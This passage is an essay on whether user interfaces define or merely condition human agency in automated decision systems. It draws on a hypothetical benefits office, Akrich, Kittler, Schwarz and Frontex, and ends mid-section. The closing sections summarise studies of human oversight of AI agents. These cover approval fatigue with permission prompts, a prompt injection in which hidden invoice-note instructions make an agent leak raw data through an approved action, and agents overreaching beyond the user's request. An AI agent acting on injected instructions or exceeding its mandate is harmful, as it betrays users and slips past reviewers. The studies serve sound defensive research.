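# Do User Interfaces Define or Condition Human Agency in Automated Decision Systems?

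## What does it mean for an interface to define or condition human agency?

A user interface consists of the displays and controls a person uses to see a computer system's output and give it instructions. An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or ranks decisions, with or without a person confirming them. Welfare offices, banks, hospitals and armed forces use such systems to sort claims, loans, patients and targets. The operator is the person who works the system, such as a caseworker or an analyst. The decision affects someone else, who usually never sees the operator's screen.

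Operators learn about their cases and act on them through the interface. Scholars disagree about whether the interface therefore fixes what operators can do, whether it is one of several influences on them, or whether it is a mistake to ask what the person can do apart from the machine.

In a hypothetical case, a benefits officer opens a claim. The screen shows the claim, the risk band the software has assigned it (low, medium or high), and two buttons, "approve" and "refuse". By law the officer may also ask the claimant for more documents before deciding, but the screen has no button for that.

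The officer has authority, the recognised right to make a decision that others must treat as made. When the officer refuses a claim, the payments department withholds the money whether or not anyone there agrees. Being right or sure does not give someone authority. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), which deals with handing creative and technical work to AI agents, observes that a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make. Similarly, the benefits software might sort claims better than the officer and still have no right to refuse one.

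Authority does not guarantee the ability to use it well. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), human intervention requires a person with both the competence and the authority to change the software's output. An officer who may overrule a "high" rating but does not know what it is based on has the authority but lacks the competence.

Some authority is interface-mediated, meaning that its holder can exercise it only through the displays and controls. The officer's authority to refuse is interface-mediated if a refusal counts only once the officer presses the button. The right to ask for documents is not, because the officer can write a letter. But if the office later accepts such requests only through the system, which has no button for them, the officer will be unable to exercise that right.

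### Capacity, exercise and feeling

Human agency can mean a person's capacity to choose and act for reasons, or the exercise of that capacity. Writers differ over which meaning comes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, starts from the capacity "to willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment", but notes that definitions remain contentious. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's glossary entry, *Agency*, is more demanding, requiring that choices turn into action with real effect. This takes decision rights, usable controls, access to an explanation, and some way to appeal or override the outcome. Of these four, only usable controls are plainly a matter of interface design.

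Counting an officer's requests for documents measures the exercise of agency, but a count of zero does not show whether the officer had the capacity to ask. An officer who could have asked but never did in a given year looks the same in the office's records as one who could not have asked.

The words "for reasons" also matter. The standard philosophical account, which the Stanford entry traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, ties action to intention. Someone who switches on a light and so alerts a burglar has done both things but intended only the first. Similarly, if the benefits software learns from past refusals, an officer who refuses one claim also nudges up the risk band of similar claimants, perhaps without knowing it.

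Feeling in control is a separate matter. Psychologists call the experience of controlling one's actions and their effects the sense of agency, and they distinguish the immediate feeling of having done something from a later judgement about it. To measure the feeling, they use an effect called intentional binding. When people act voluntarily and cause a clear outcome, they tend to perceive the action and the outcome as closer together in time than they were. Researchers can therefore ask people to estimate the interval without mentioning control.

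Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used this method to study people who give a computer an instruction and leave it to act. In the first experiment, participants pressed either the spacebar, which stood for a general instruction, or one of four arrow keys, which stood for a specific one, and the computer responded with a spoken command. A second experiment used a game to give the outcomes some meaning. Participants felt agency over the computer's initial action but not over the final outcome. When asked afterwards, however, they judged themselves to be the cause of the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. An officer whose click sets off a refusal letter and a withheld payment is in a loosely similar position, though a benefits office differs greatly from a game.

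People can also feel agency over actions they did not cause. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies in which electrical stimulation moved participants' muscles before they could respond to an event themselves. Participants felt more agency when the stimulation was slightly delayed, though it still came before their own response would have. So a survey in which officers report feeling in control would not show that they are in control. Bennett and colleagues warn that designers and employers can exploit this difference, and they cite companies that let workers manage some parts of their own work in a way that led to wider, sometimes undignified, restrictions.

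### How many things "agency" can mean

Bennett and colleagues reviewed research on human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. They searched leading HCI publications for papers with "agency" or "autonomy" in the abstract or keywords, found 207, and dropped 46 that did not discuss human agency or autonomy. That left 161 papers from 1990 to 2022. Only 58 of them gave an explicit definition. In another 47, readers could infer the meaning from context, and in 55 the meaning was less clear or inconsistent. One of those 55 began from the position that agency arises from a network and belongs to no single artefact, but a page later referred to "the agency of the artifacts".

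The reviewers then sorted the papers by the aspects of agency they covered, and a paper could fall under several headings. Agency involved execution (carrying out a task) in 122 papers and decision (choosing) in 99. Forty-one papers dealt with whether outcomes matched the user's values and goals, regardless of who brought them about, and 24 with how technology shapes those values and goals. The reviewers also recorded whether a paper dealt with people's material ability to affect things (113 papers) or with their experience of doing so (79). The time-scales were a few seconds in 13 papers, up to a few hours in 113, and days or more in 77.

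By these measures, the benefits officer can have a lot of agency in one respect and little in another. The officer executes every refusal, but may have little part in the decision if in practice the officer refuses whatever the software marks "high". The outcome also may not fit the officer's values, even if the officer often disagrees with the software. Agency depends on the time-scale too. Over one afternoon the officer may have only the two buttons, but over five years the same officer may learn whom to telephone, or persuade the office to add a third button.

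I suspect that some of the quarrel over interfaces comes from this spread of meanings.

A screen may well determine how an officer carries out a refusal, but it is much less likely to determine what the officer values.

### The three views

Stated as precisely as their defenders would need, the positions are these:

- On the defining view, the interface fixes what an operator's agency in the system consists of, so that an action without a control is not something the operator can do there.
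- On the conditioning view, the interface makes some actions easier, harder or impossible, but it is one influence among several, alongside skill, rank, law, workload and data.
- On the relational view, agency emerges from relations between human and non-human components and is a trait of neither.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) takes a position close to the defining view. It argues that AI systems turn need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and risk into a probability before anyone makes a decision, so authority "operates through the formation of the option-space itself". The argument covers more than screens, since someone chose those categories long before anyone designed the interface, but the operator encounters them on the screen.

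*Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) uses the vocabulary of the conditioning view. In its account, learners who use AI-driven teaching systems can still act, but defaults, rankings and constraints "condition their actions".

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman takes the relational view in *Agencies in Technology Design*, which examines how capacities for action take shape at the human-machine interface. She opens with a line from the theorist Karen Barad: "Agency is not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings of the world." *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief on distributed agency, presents a milder version. Distributed agency is agency spread over people and machines that act together, and the brief describes a spectrum with more room for human agency at one end and for machine agency at the other. Unlike Barad's sentence, this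 description still allows people and machines to each have some agency of their own.

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) describes matters such as who clicks, who decides and who sees what as "governance" choices embedded in the interface. Defenders of the defining and conditioning views could both accept this, but they would disagree about whether anything else also governs the operator.

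### "Define" and "condition"

The rules of chess define castling. Without them, a player who moves a king and a rook together has only moved two pieces of wood. A chess clock conditions the game. It makes some moves hasty and others impossible in the time left, but it does not determine what counts as a move. A condition can therefore make an action impossible without defining it, as a locked door does.

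In *The Human Condition*, the political thinker Hannah Arendt made a related distinction. She listed the conditions of human existence as life itself, birth and death, the world of things, plurality (the fact that people live among others) and the earth. She argued that these can never explain what we are or answer the question of who we are, because "they never condition us absolutely". In the Hannah Arendt Center's *We Create the Conditions that Condition Us* (2013), Lance Strate discusses Arendt's point that the things people make also condition their makers. Strate adds that people stop noticing such conditions as they get used to them. An officer who has worked with two buttons for years may no longer notice that a third is missing.

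Arendt's remark provides useful vocabulary, but it does not refute the defining view. Arendt was writing about what human beings are, whereas the defining view concerns only agency within a system. A person whom no condition determines absolutely may still have no way to put a claim on hold. Strate's reading also stresses that people and their surroundings shape each other, which a defender of the relational view could welcome.

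### What each view implies about the officer

On the defining view, the officer's agency in the system is a choice between approving and refusing a claim that already carries a risk band. The officer has a legal right to ask for documents, but cannot do so in the system. A defender of this view would add that the band matters as much as the buttons, because the officer sees the claimant rated "medium" or "high" risk before reading the file.

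A defender of the conditioning view would reply that the officer can still make the request by telephone. The missing button makes the request slower and leaves it out of the system's records, so fewer officers will bother. Whether this officer bothers depends on how long the queue is, whether a manager objects to delays, and whether the officer knows the law. The actions a screen makes possible also depend on who is using it. Psychologists use the term "affordance" for a possibility for action that an object offers a particular user in a particular setting.

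On the relational view, both accounts are wrong to start by asking what the officer can do and then how much of that the screen takes away. Neither the officer nor the software alone could refuse a claim because it is high-risk, since the officer relies on the software for the risk bands and the software has no authority to refuse. The capacity belongs to the whole arrangement of officer, software, claim form, past data and office rules.

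### Observations that would tell the views apart

If "agency in the system" simply means whatever the controls permit, the view that the interface defines agency is true by definition, and no observation could count against it. The view is worth arguing over only if it concerns what operators manage to bring about in the cases before them, including by telephone, because it then has consequences that someone could check.

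Suppose first that the office adds a button marked "ask for documents" to its interface but keeps the same officers, law and caseload. Defenders of the defining view should expect a new kind of action, while defenders of the conditioning view should expect an increase, perhaps a large one, in something officers already did. A large rise in requests would fit both views, so the test is whether officers obtained documents before the change. If they already did so by letter or telephone, the old screen did not define what they could do.

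The screen could also stay the same while an officer with twenty years' experience replaces a trainee. The defining view allows the two to press different buttons, since nobody holds that an interface makes the choice. But it rules out the veteran getting results that the trainee cannot get with the same controls. If veterans regularly do, then what operators can do depends partly on their skill, as the conditioning view implies.

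The setting can also change while the officer and the screen stay the same. The caseload may double, or a manager may start requiring a written explanation whenever an officer overrides the software's recommendation. If overrides then fall sharply, something outside the interface has changed how officers exercise their agency. A defender of the defining view could answer that officers still have the same capacity and have merely stopped using it. That answer is reasonable up to a point, but it is less convincing if the caseload leaves forty seconds per claim and a telephone call takes ten minutes.

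The relational view is harder to test in this way. Imagine that officers in a quiet office and a busy one both ask for documents in 2 of every 100 claims. Both offices add the button, and the figure rises to 12 in the quiet office and 3 in the busy one. The button adds ten requests per 100 claims in one office and one in the other, so it has no single effect that is independent of the office. This result fits the relational view, but it fits the conditioning view equally well, because influences often depend on one another, as fertiliser helps a crop more when it rains.

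Moving officers between offices with different software would be more informative. If an officer who is good at catching the software's mistakes stays good at it after the move, the ability looks like a trait of the person. If the officer loses the ability and their replacement soon shows it, it looks more like a property of the office and its software.

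## Why would the interface define what an operator can do?

The defining view can sound like an exaggeration, since a benefits officer who sits down at a computer does not lose the use of the telephone. Its best defence is an argument about what a decision is inside a system. The argument has three premises:

- A decision takes effect in the system only as an input that the interface accepts.
- An operator who relies on the screen cannot treat two cases differently if they look identical there.
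- The operator has no other means of learning about a case or deciding it.

If all three hold, an operator can handle a case only by responding to what the screen displays with an input the controls accept. Whoever designs the interface therefore determines what the operator can know and choose.

Suppose the payments software in the benefits office reads a single field, which contains either "approve" or "refuse". An officer who refuses a claim after an hour's worry makes the same entry as one who refuses it without thinking. An officer who thinks the claimant is probably entitled, but would like to see a payslip, still has to enter one of the two words.

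Limiting what the officer knows has a similar effect. Suppose two claimants both appear as "high" risk. One has moved house four times in a year to escape a violent partner, and the software treats frequent moves as a warning sign. The other has hidden a second income. If the officer sees only the risk band, even a careful officer cannot tell them apart. Tossing a coin over every "high" claim might give the two different answers, but each would have run the same risk of refusal.

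Suppose 30 of every 100 claims marked "high" come from people who are not entitled to the money. Refusing all 100 would wrongly deny 70 people, approving all 100 would wrongly pay 30, and refusing half at random would, on average, wrongly deny 35 and wrongly pay 15. An officer with only the band to go on, however conscientious, cannot expect to make fewer than 30 mistakes.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that officers have no means of acting outside the interface, which is false of any officer who can phone the claimant. But an office can make it true by moving its officers to a distant site, leaving telephone numbers off the screen and instructing the payments department to ignore letters.

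### Counting the officer's options

An officer follows a fixed rule if they always press the same button for the same displayed category. If the screen can show k categories and offers m buttons, the officer has m choices for each category, so there are m to the power k possible fixed rules.

| Categories shown (k) | Buttons (m) | Fixed rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
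| 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 |

With three bands and two buttons, the officer has eight rules to choose from. Four are perverse because they treat a lower band more harshly than a higher one, such as refusing only the "low" claims. The other four are to refuse nobody, refuse "high", refuse "medium" and "high", or refuse everybody.

An officer needs both options and information to treat claims differently, as two extreme cases show. An officer whose only button is "confirm" can follow only one rule, which is to confirm every claim, and a more detailed display would not add another. An officer with two buttons but no risk bands, and nothing else to distinguish the claims, can only approve them all or refuse them all.

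Adding "ask for documents" raises the number of possible rules from 8 to 27. If asking counts as harsher than approving and milder than refusing, the number of rules that respect the order of the bands rises from four to ten. These counts understate the change, because asking also gives the officer new information. Suppose the documents either support the claim or do not, and the officer then approves or refuses. For each band, the officer can now approve at once, refuse at once, or ask and follow one of four plans for the two possible results, which makes six options per band and 216 plans in all. The button would also let the officer separate the honest from the dishonest among those 100 "high" claims, which neither of the original buttons could do.

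The totals are small only if the band is all the officer sees, but the screen also shows the claim. One yes-or-no answer on the form, such as whether the claimant has children, doubles the categories to six and raises the number of possible rules for two buttons from 8 to 64. A form with twenty such answers allows more rules than anyone could write down. A defender of the defining view can reply that an officer with forty seconds per claim will read the band and little else. That may well be so, but then the queue also limits what the officer can do.

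More controls do not always give an operator more agency. In human-computer interaction research, Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, drew a curve in which agency rises as a system goes from no controls to a few, then levels off or falls as extra controls overwhelm the user. They call the curve "notional", and it is a guess without data behind it. The guess is sensible, because an officer with forty buttons and forty seconds to act would probably use only a few of them.

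The same paper gives two more reasons for not just counting buttons. First, controls differ in how much they affect. In a program that summarises documents, for instance, removing a whole source changes more than removing a word. Second, some controls do nothing. Adenuga and Dodge give the examples of buttons at pedestrian crossings and the "close door" button in lifts, and cite research in which social media users were more satisfied when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. A dummy button doesn't increase what the officer can bring about, so m should count only the buttons with different effects.

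### An authority with no button

The argument matters most when the law gives an officer a power but the interface has no control for using it, as with the benefits officer's right to ask for documents. That right gives the officer more than permission to write letters only if other people act on the request. The claimant must reply, the office must keep the claim open until then, and the reply must reach the officer.

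Suppose an officer could do all this by signing the old paper form, and the new system has no equivalent button. The software refuses any claim that has waited fourteen days. The post room checks incoming documents against a list of requests, which the system compiles from button presses. An officer can still write to the claimant, but the request never reaches the list, so the post room sends the payslips back and the software refuses the claim on the fourteenth day. The officer still has the power under the law, but nobody in the building acts as if the officer had used it.

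Defenders of the defining view can argue that the officer would have had no effective way to ask. They can accept a lawyer's objection that the power still exists and that the claimant could appeal, because the officer would neither bring that appeal nor decide it.

This can happen without anyone intending it. The designers may have left the button out to keep the screen simple or to stop officers putting off hard cases. In a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), the sociologist Madeleine Akrich described a real device that lacked a control for similar reasons. It was a lighting kit for poorer countries, with a solar panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp. The kit resulted from a government agency's effort to promote new energy sources and help the French photoelectric industry find a market. The designers left a separate switch out of the circuit because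 people might use it to get into the wiring and damage the kit. The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach, and users often had trouble turning the light on or off.

Other features had similar effects. Non-standard plugs and wires of fixed length made it hard to fit the kit to rooms of different sizes. Shops outside the capital did not stock the right tubes or the watertight batteries. The contractor forbade users to call a local electrician, and promised to come twice a year instead. In Akrich's words, the kit allowed for "only a docile user". Each choice made sense to the designers, who had to satisfy the donating agency and the receiving government, neither of which would use the lamp.

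### Scripts and configured users

Akrich uses the word "script" for the assumptions about users that designers build into an object. Like a film script, it sets out a framework of action, with parts for people to play and a space to play them in. In the benefits screen's script, the officer's part is to read a band and give a verdict, and there is no part for someone who makes enquiries.

Akrich's idea helps the defining view explain well how other people's decisions come to limit an operator, but her own claim is weaker. People may refuse the role a device's design gives them or invent another. She warns against inferring a device's uses from its design alone, which she thinks comes close to technological determinism (the doctrine that technology dictates social life). She adds that she would not have noticed how many instructions the lighting kit contained if its users had been as docile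 as its designers hoped.

Her other cases also vary in how much the object constrains people. In rural Senegal, an administration gave youth groups small generators, which the groups rented out to villagers who paid for the fuel. The separate fuel tank helped make this possible by separating the cost of running a generator from the cost of buying one. Akrich says the constraint on users was relatively weak. In the Ivory Coast, the state made electrification depend on dividing village land into public and private property, which excluded the old collective forms of representation. Even there, she argues, the authorities first had to interest people in the roles and persuade them to take part.

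Steve Woolgar, another sociologist, is the usual source for the stronger-sounding claim that designers "configure" users. He spent eighteen months as an assistant project manager in a company that made microcomputers, mainly for schools, and wrote about it in Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991). He describes configuring users as working to "define, enable and constrain" them, and a defender of the conditioning view could accept the last two verbs. He also introduces the idea cautiously, writing that the machine "effectively attempts" to configure the user.

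Woolgar's observations at the company explain the caution, because they show that people there were partly guessing about the user they were configuring. The engineers, sales staff and technical writers gave different accounts of what the user was like, and some groups claimed to know more than others. When the writers planned trials of the new machine, confidentiality prevented them from recruiting members of the public, so they discussed looking for "true novices" among the company's own employees.

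Woolgar also treats the machine as a text that users read. In principle a text allows any reading, but its organisation makes some readings easier to reach than others. He presents this as a metaphor to explore and does not insist that machines really are texts.

Later researchers thought Woolgar had watched the wrong people, or too few of them. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams argue in *Method Matters in the Social Study of Technology* that studying what designers do and say about an imagined user gives a very limited account of how designers and users affect each other. They contrast this approach with that of Mackay and colleagues (2000), who followed a technology into use in *Reconfiguring the user*. That paper examined a way of building software that involves users throughout, and found that users and the designers' own organisations also configured the designers. Woolgar's study is therefore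 good evidence that companies try to settle in advance what users will do, but not that they succeed.

### Power below the screen, and the feeling of command

The German media theorist Friedrich Kittler looked inside the processor for the power to permit and forbid. His essay *Protected Mode* (Kittler, 1997) is about a change in Intel's chips. The early 8086 made no distinction between commands and data, and hobbyists could do more or less what they liked with it. From the 80286 onwards, the chips had a "protected mode" that separated the operating system from its users. This mode gave each program one of four privilege levels, and on the 80386 it reserved input and output commands for the highest level.

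Kittler describes anyone who writes an essay on such a machine as "a subject or underling of the Microsoft Corporation". He gives the example of a user who installs a utility to get more memory, then finds that a debugging program that worked the day before now fails, because the utility has locked every privileged command without warning. Kittler compares this with the political theorist Carl Schmitt's thesis that power comes down to control of access, as with the office outside a ruler's door. Users can't talk to a privilege level, however, as a petitioner could to the secretary in that office.

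Kittler comes closer to the full defining view than the other writers discussed here, but he gives up much of it in the same essay. The registers in which the chip records access rights have to be accessible, or the chip could not use them. Intel's manual repeats a limit on memory about 170 times as if it were fixed, but one subordinate clause shows that it is set at start-up. Kittler reckons that about a hundred lines of low-level code can get round the limit and raise the usable memory from one megabyte to four gigabytes. He takes Intel's precautions to show "the impossibility of perfect access control". So even at the level of the chip, what people can do depends on what they know. The benefits officer is unlikely to know any of this, though somebody in the IT department might.

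Wendy Chun, a theorist of digital media, is more interested in how control feels. A passage from her *Programmed Visions*, which the online notebook Whiki reproduces in *Chun 2011*, says interfaces offer "a simpler, more reassuring analog of power", in which the user seems to be the sovereign source of what happens. The user keeps mapping the world and so becomes something others can map. Public Seminar's *Wendy Chun on Software and the Machine* (2015) describes the same idea as mastery, saying people feel empowered by interfaces that inform them about past events and possible futures.

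Suppose the benefits office adds filters, coloured charts and a queue that officers can sort as they please. The officers may well feel more in command, but if they still decide by band alone, three bands and two buttons still allow only eight rules. Chun helps the defining view most here, because she offers a reason why operators might not notice how little they can choose.

According to notes at snurb.info on one of her talks, Chun argues that software produces users and defines them "to some extent", for example by giving each a folder called "My Documents". She does not claim that it fixes their actions. The illusion lies in how people act, even when they know better, so an officer can know that "high" is a statistical guess and still treat it as a fact with every click. In the passage that Whiki reproduces, Chun also denies that interfaces are "simply ideological", since they help people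 find their way around a complicated world.

### Diminished moral agency

In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Elke Schwarz argues that as digital systems and interfaces come to dominate military work, they diminish people's capacity to decide and act as moral agents. An interface turns a computer's data into something a person can understand, which always involves some distortion and loss. Interfaces also tend to prompt people to act when they might have waited. Schwarz gives the everyday example of the red symbol on a messaging app. After a while, users anticipate the symbol, and being ready to react becomes normal.

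Schwarz discusses a prototype that bears directly on the premise about identical cases. Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam designed an "ethical governor" for armed unmanned systems, software that compares a possible use of lethal force with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The operator's screen shows whether the software grants or denies permission to fire, with a tab for the reasons. Two operators together can override the recommendation by entering a key.

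The override formally gives operators broad power, but it does little for them if they cannot tell when to use it. Schwarz points out that the software could not flag a case in which it had mistaken a fighter who was laying down arms for a legitimate target. The operators would see the same display as for a fighter who was still armed, so without another source of information they would have no reason to use the override.

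Still, Schwarz describes moral agency as "diminished", which implies that it can recover. Schwarz recommends practice in moral reasoning, so that people have already thought about similar dilemmas when they face one. If training can restore moral agency while the screen stays the same, the screen does not define it. The evidence is also indirect. Schwarz acknowledges that there is too little research on military interfaces and extends findings about commercial ones, saying it is "not a stretch" to expect the same effects. That is a reasonable conjecture, but games companies and armies prompt people to act for different reasons, since a games company wants its players to keep playing and an army wants its operators to hit the right target.

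### The interface as a process or a relation

Alexander Galloway and Branden Hookway, whose books are often cited in writing on interfaces, use the word "interface" to mean more than displays and controls. In *The Interface Effect*, Galloway treats the computer as a "mode of mediation". He writes that an interface is "not a thing" but always an effect, a process or a translation, in a passage quoted in *Mediation and Contemporary Digital Media*. *The Next Level*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes this as a move from stable objects towards processes.

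In Galloway's sense, the benefits officer's interface would include the whole translation of a claimant's life into the word "high". This makes the defining view more plausible, since the officer cannot undo that translation by looking harder at the screen. It also makes the view less informative. If "interface" covers the form, the data, the statistical model and the choice of three bands, the claim that it defines the officer's agency means little more than that the whole system does, and redesigning the screen would leave most of that system unchanged.

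Hookway's *Interface* (2014) opens by describing the interface as a way of relating to technology, rather than as technology itself. Human and machine create this relation together through what they do. In the extracts that Whiki collects under *Hookway 2014*, the interface "only comes into being" when distinct things enter into an active relation. It keeps them separate but also joins them into a system with its own characteristics.

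Hookway's position is nearer to the relational view than to plain determinism, though one of his images could come from a defender of the defining view. He describes the interface as both the passage through a threshold and "the judge sitting upon the threshold", who determines what may get through and how. The officer's request for documents is a good example of something the interface does not let through. But in the same pages Hookway pairs every restriction with an opening: the interface disciplines and enables, confines and opens up, excludes and includes. And since the person's activity is part of the relation, an interface in his sense could not fix an operator's agency from outside.

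Hadler's editorial *Beyond UX* is an example of how this literature mixes strong and weak claims. Hadler writes that the interface "governs its users", but also suggests that it belongs to neither the machine nor the user and negotiates the limits of both. "Governs" refers to commercial services that hold people's attention for profit. Hadler notes that these services record how people misuse them, and that a misuse may later become a feature. Users can therefore influence the design as well as follow it.

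### The Frontex reporting application

One example is the Joint Operations Reporting Application, which Frontex, the European Union's border and coast guard agency, launched in 2011. Officials use it to send, check, retrieve and display data about operations that Frontex coordinates. One part takes incident reports, and another plots the incidents on maps and satellite images, where a border crossing can appear as a green dot.

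One argument from international relations is that the application both centralises and decentralises governance, the work of reaching collective decisions. It centralises by gathering reports from many places into one picture. Its clean maps and simple shapes also look neutral, so decision-makers come to rely on them. The picture leaves out the disputes and delays behind each report, and the history and rights of the people in the boat, so someone who looks only at the map sees dots that need managing.

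The claim about decentralising starts from the fact that the application cannot run without electricity, cables, computers and many people. It then concludes that the capacity to decide is spread over all of them. This second part is weaker because it stretches the word "decide". A power cut could stop Frontex from using the application, but the cables and electricity have no authority to make decisions.

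The history of the records is better evidence. In 2020 Frontex was accused of involvement in pushbacks, the illegal forcing of migrants back to countries where they might be in danger. In 2022 Lighthouse Reports, *Der Spiegel*, *Le Monde* and two Swiss media partners reported that the application contained pushbacks labelled "prevention of departure". The label gave the impression that a non-European country had stopped the boat in its own waters before it could leave. Journalists and campaigners then used these entries, which officials had made for border enforcement, to expose the practice and press for investigations.

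The example supports the premise about identical cases. The same label covered both a boat that a coastguard kept from leaving and a boat that Frontex and the Greek authorities had helped force back, so an official who had only the label could not respond to them differently.

This example counts against the idea that a design settles what its users do, because the application's stated purpose was the exchange of information and people used it to conceal. Such repurposing is central to the argument from international relations, which draws on Suchman and Barad to locate politics in what people and machines do together. According to this argument, designers cannot foresee everything that people and machines will do together. In its other examples, feminists in Latin America have attached anti-feminist hashtags to their own posts to reach more people. Survivors of the Tel al-Zaatar refugee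 camp, destroyed in 1976, and their descendants have turned Facebook groups into an archive. Violent partners have used smart thermostats to freeze the women they were harassing.

The Frontex entries damage the defining view more than the other examples do. The feminists and the survivors used controls the platforms had given them, so a defender could say they merely found unexpected uses that the interface allowed. The Frontex entries are harder to explain that way, because the list of labels limited what anyone could write in the record but not what anyone did at sea. And those who chose a misleading label could mislead their readers only if they knew something about the boat that the map would not show.

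## How much does changing the interface change what operators do?

The argument that interfaces define agency applies to operators who can learn about a case and act on it only through the interface. Most operators have some other way, so only measurement can show how much the interface matters. Few studies change only the display or the controls, and some of the most striking figures come from comparisons in which several things changed at once.

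### Permission prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked the developer before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several subscription plans. In this mode, a model called a classifier does most of the reviewing by separating acceptable actions from dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figures behind the change.

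Users approved 97% of permission prompts. This rate is consistent with careful review, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate and blamed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

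A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers stopped it in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, but would have allowed 6 that testers stopped.

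The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Still, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, cites work showing that people pay less attention to warnings as they repeat. If the drop is real, operators' behaviour changed a great deal while the prompt's design stayed the same.

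This experiment compares people with a classifier, not one interface with another, so we can't infer from the 89% how well people would do with a better display. The testers were also working on somebody else's code in an environment built for the study, which may have made them less careful than they would be in their own work. Anthropic sells the product and reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, so it has reasons besides safety to prefer fewer prompts.

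Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose different modes may also do different work.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This difference between two kinds of dialogue in the same product is the best hint of an interface effect.

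Part of the reason may be what each dialogue shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts plans among the most informative things that agents ask people to approve, whereas most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) adds that prompts show commands but not their effects on the user's files. For instance, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. The paper examined 290 reports and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval.

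However, plans and commands differ in more than their display. A developer can reject a plan because they would like the work done another way, and doing so before the work starts causes little disruption. A command usually comes up during a task the developer has already agreed to, so refusing it delays the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so they are poor evidence of what users want. The content, stakes, timing and probably frequency of approval requests all change along with the display. To isolate the display's effect, researchers would have to show people the same action, with the same consequences, in different forms.

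### The same action on different displays

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless. A reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what the user asked for and how the agent made the file.

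Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Twenty volunteers used each of four displays.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
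| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Harmful approvals fell by 31 percentage points from the first display to the last, mostly because reviewers were given more facts. The last two displays contained the same facts, arranged differently. After adjustment, the difference between them was 7.9 points in favour of the rearranged display, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against it. The study was exploratory and had no preregistered analysis plan.

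This is good evidence for the defining view's premise about cases that look identical on the screen. When reviewers saw only a short description, a file of totals could look the same as a file of raw rows. But the study also shows the limits of a better screen, since reviewers with every relevant fact in front of them still approved 29 of 120 harmful requests. When the violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the two fullest displays.

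The best display also added about 17 seconds to the median decision. A benefits officer who handled 200 claims a day would need almost another hour a day, and an office that did not provide that time might lose much of the improvement.

Giving operators more controls can make them less protective. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model passed to them. A third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private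 data.

People with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action, though both groups read the same descriptions.

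Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but this is a guess, because the designs differed in several ways and we can't tell from the study which difference mattered. Yan also recruited some later participants only for the rules group, which weakens the comparison. Participants reported high control under all three designs, so their sense of control didn't indicate which design protected them best.

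### How strongly advice pulls

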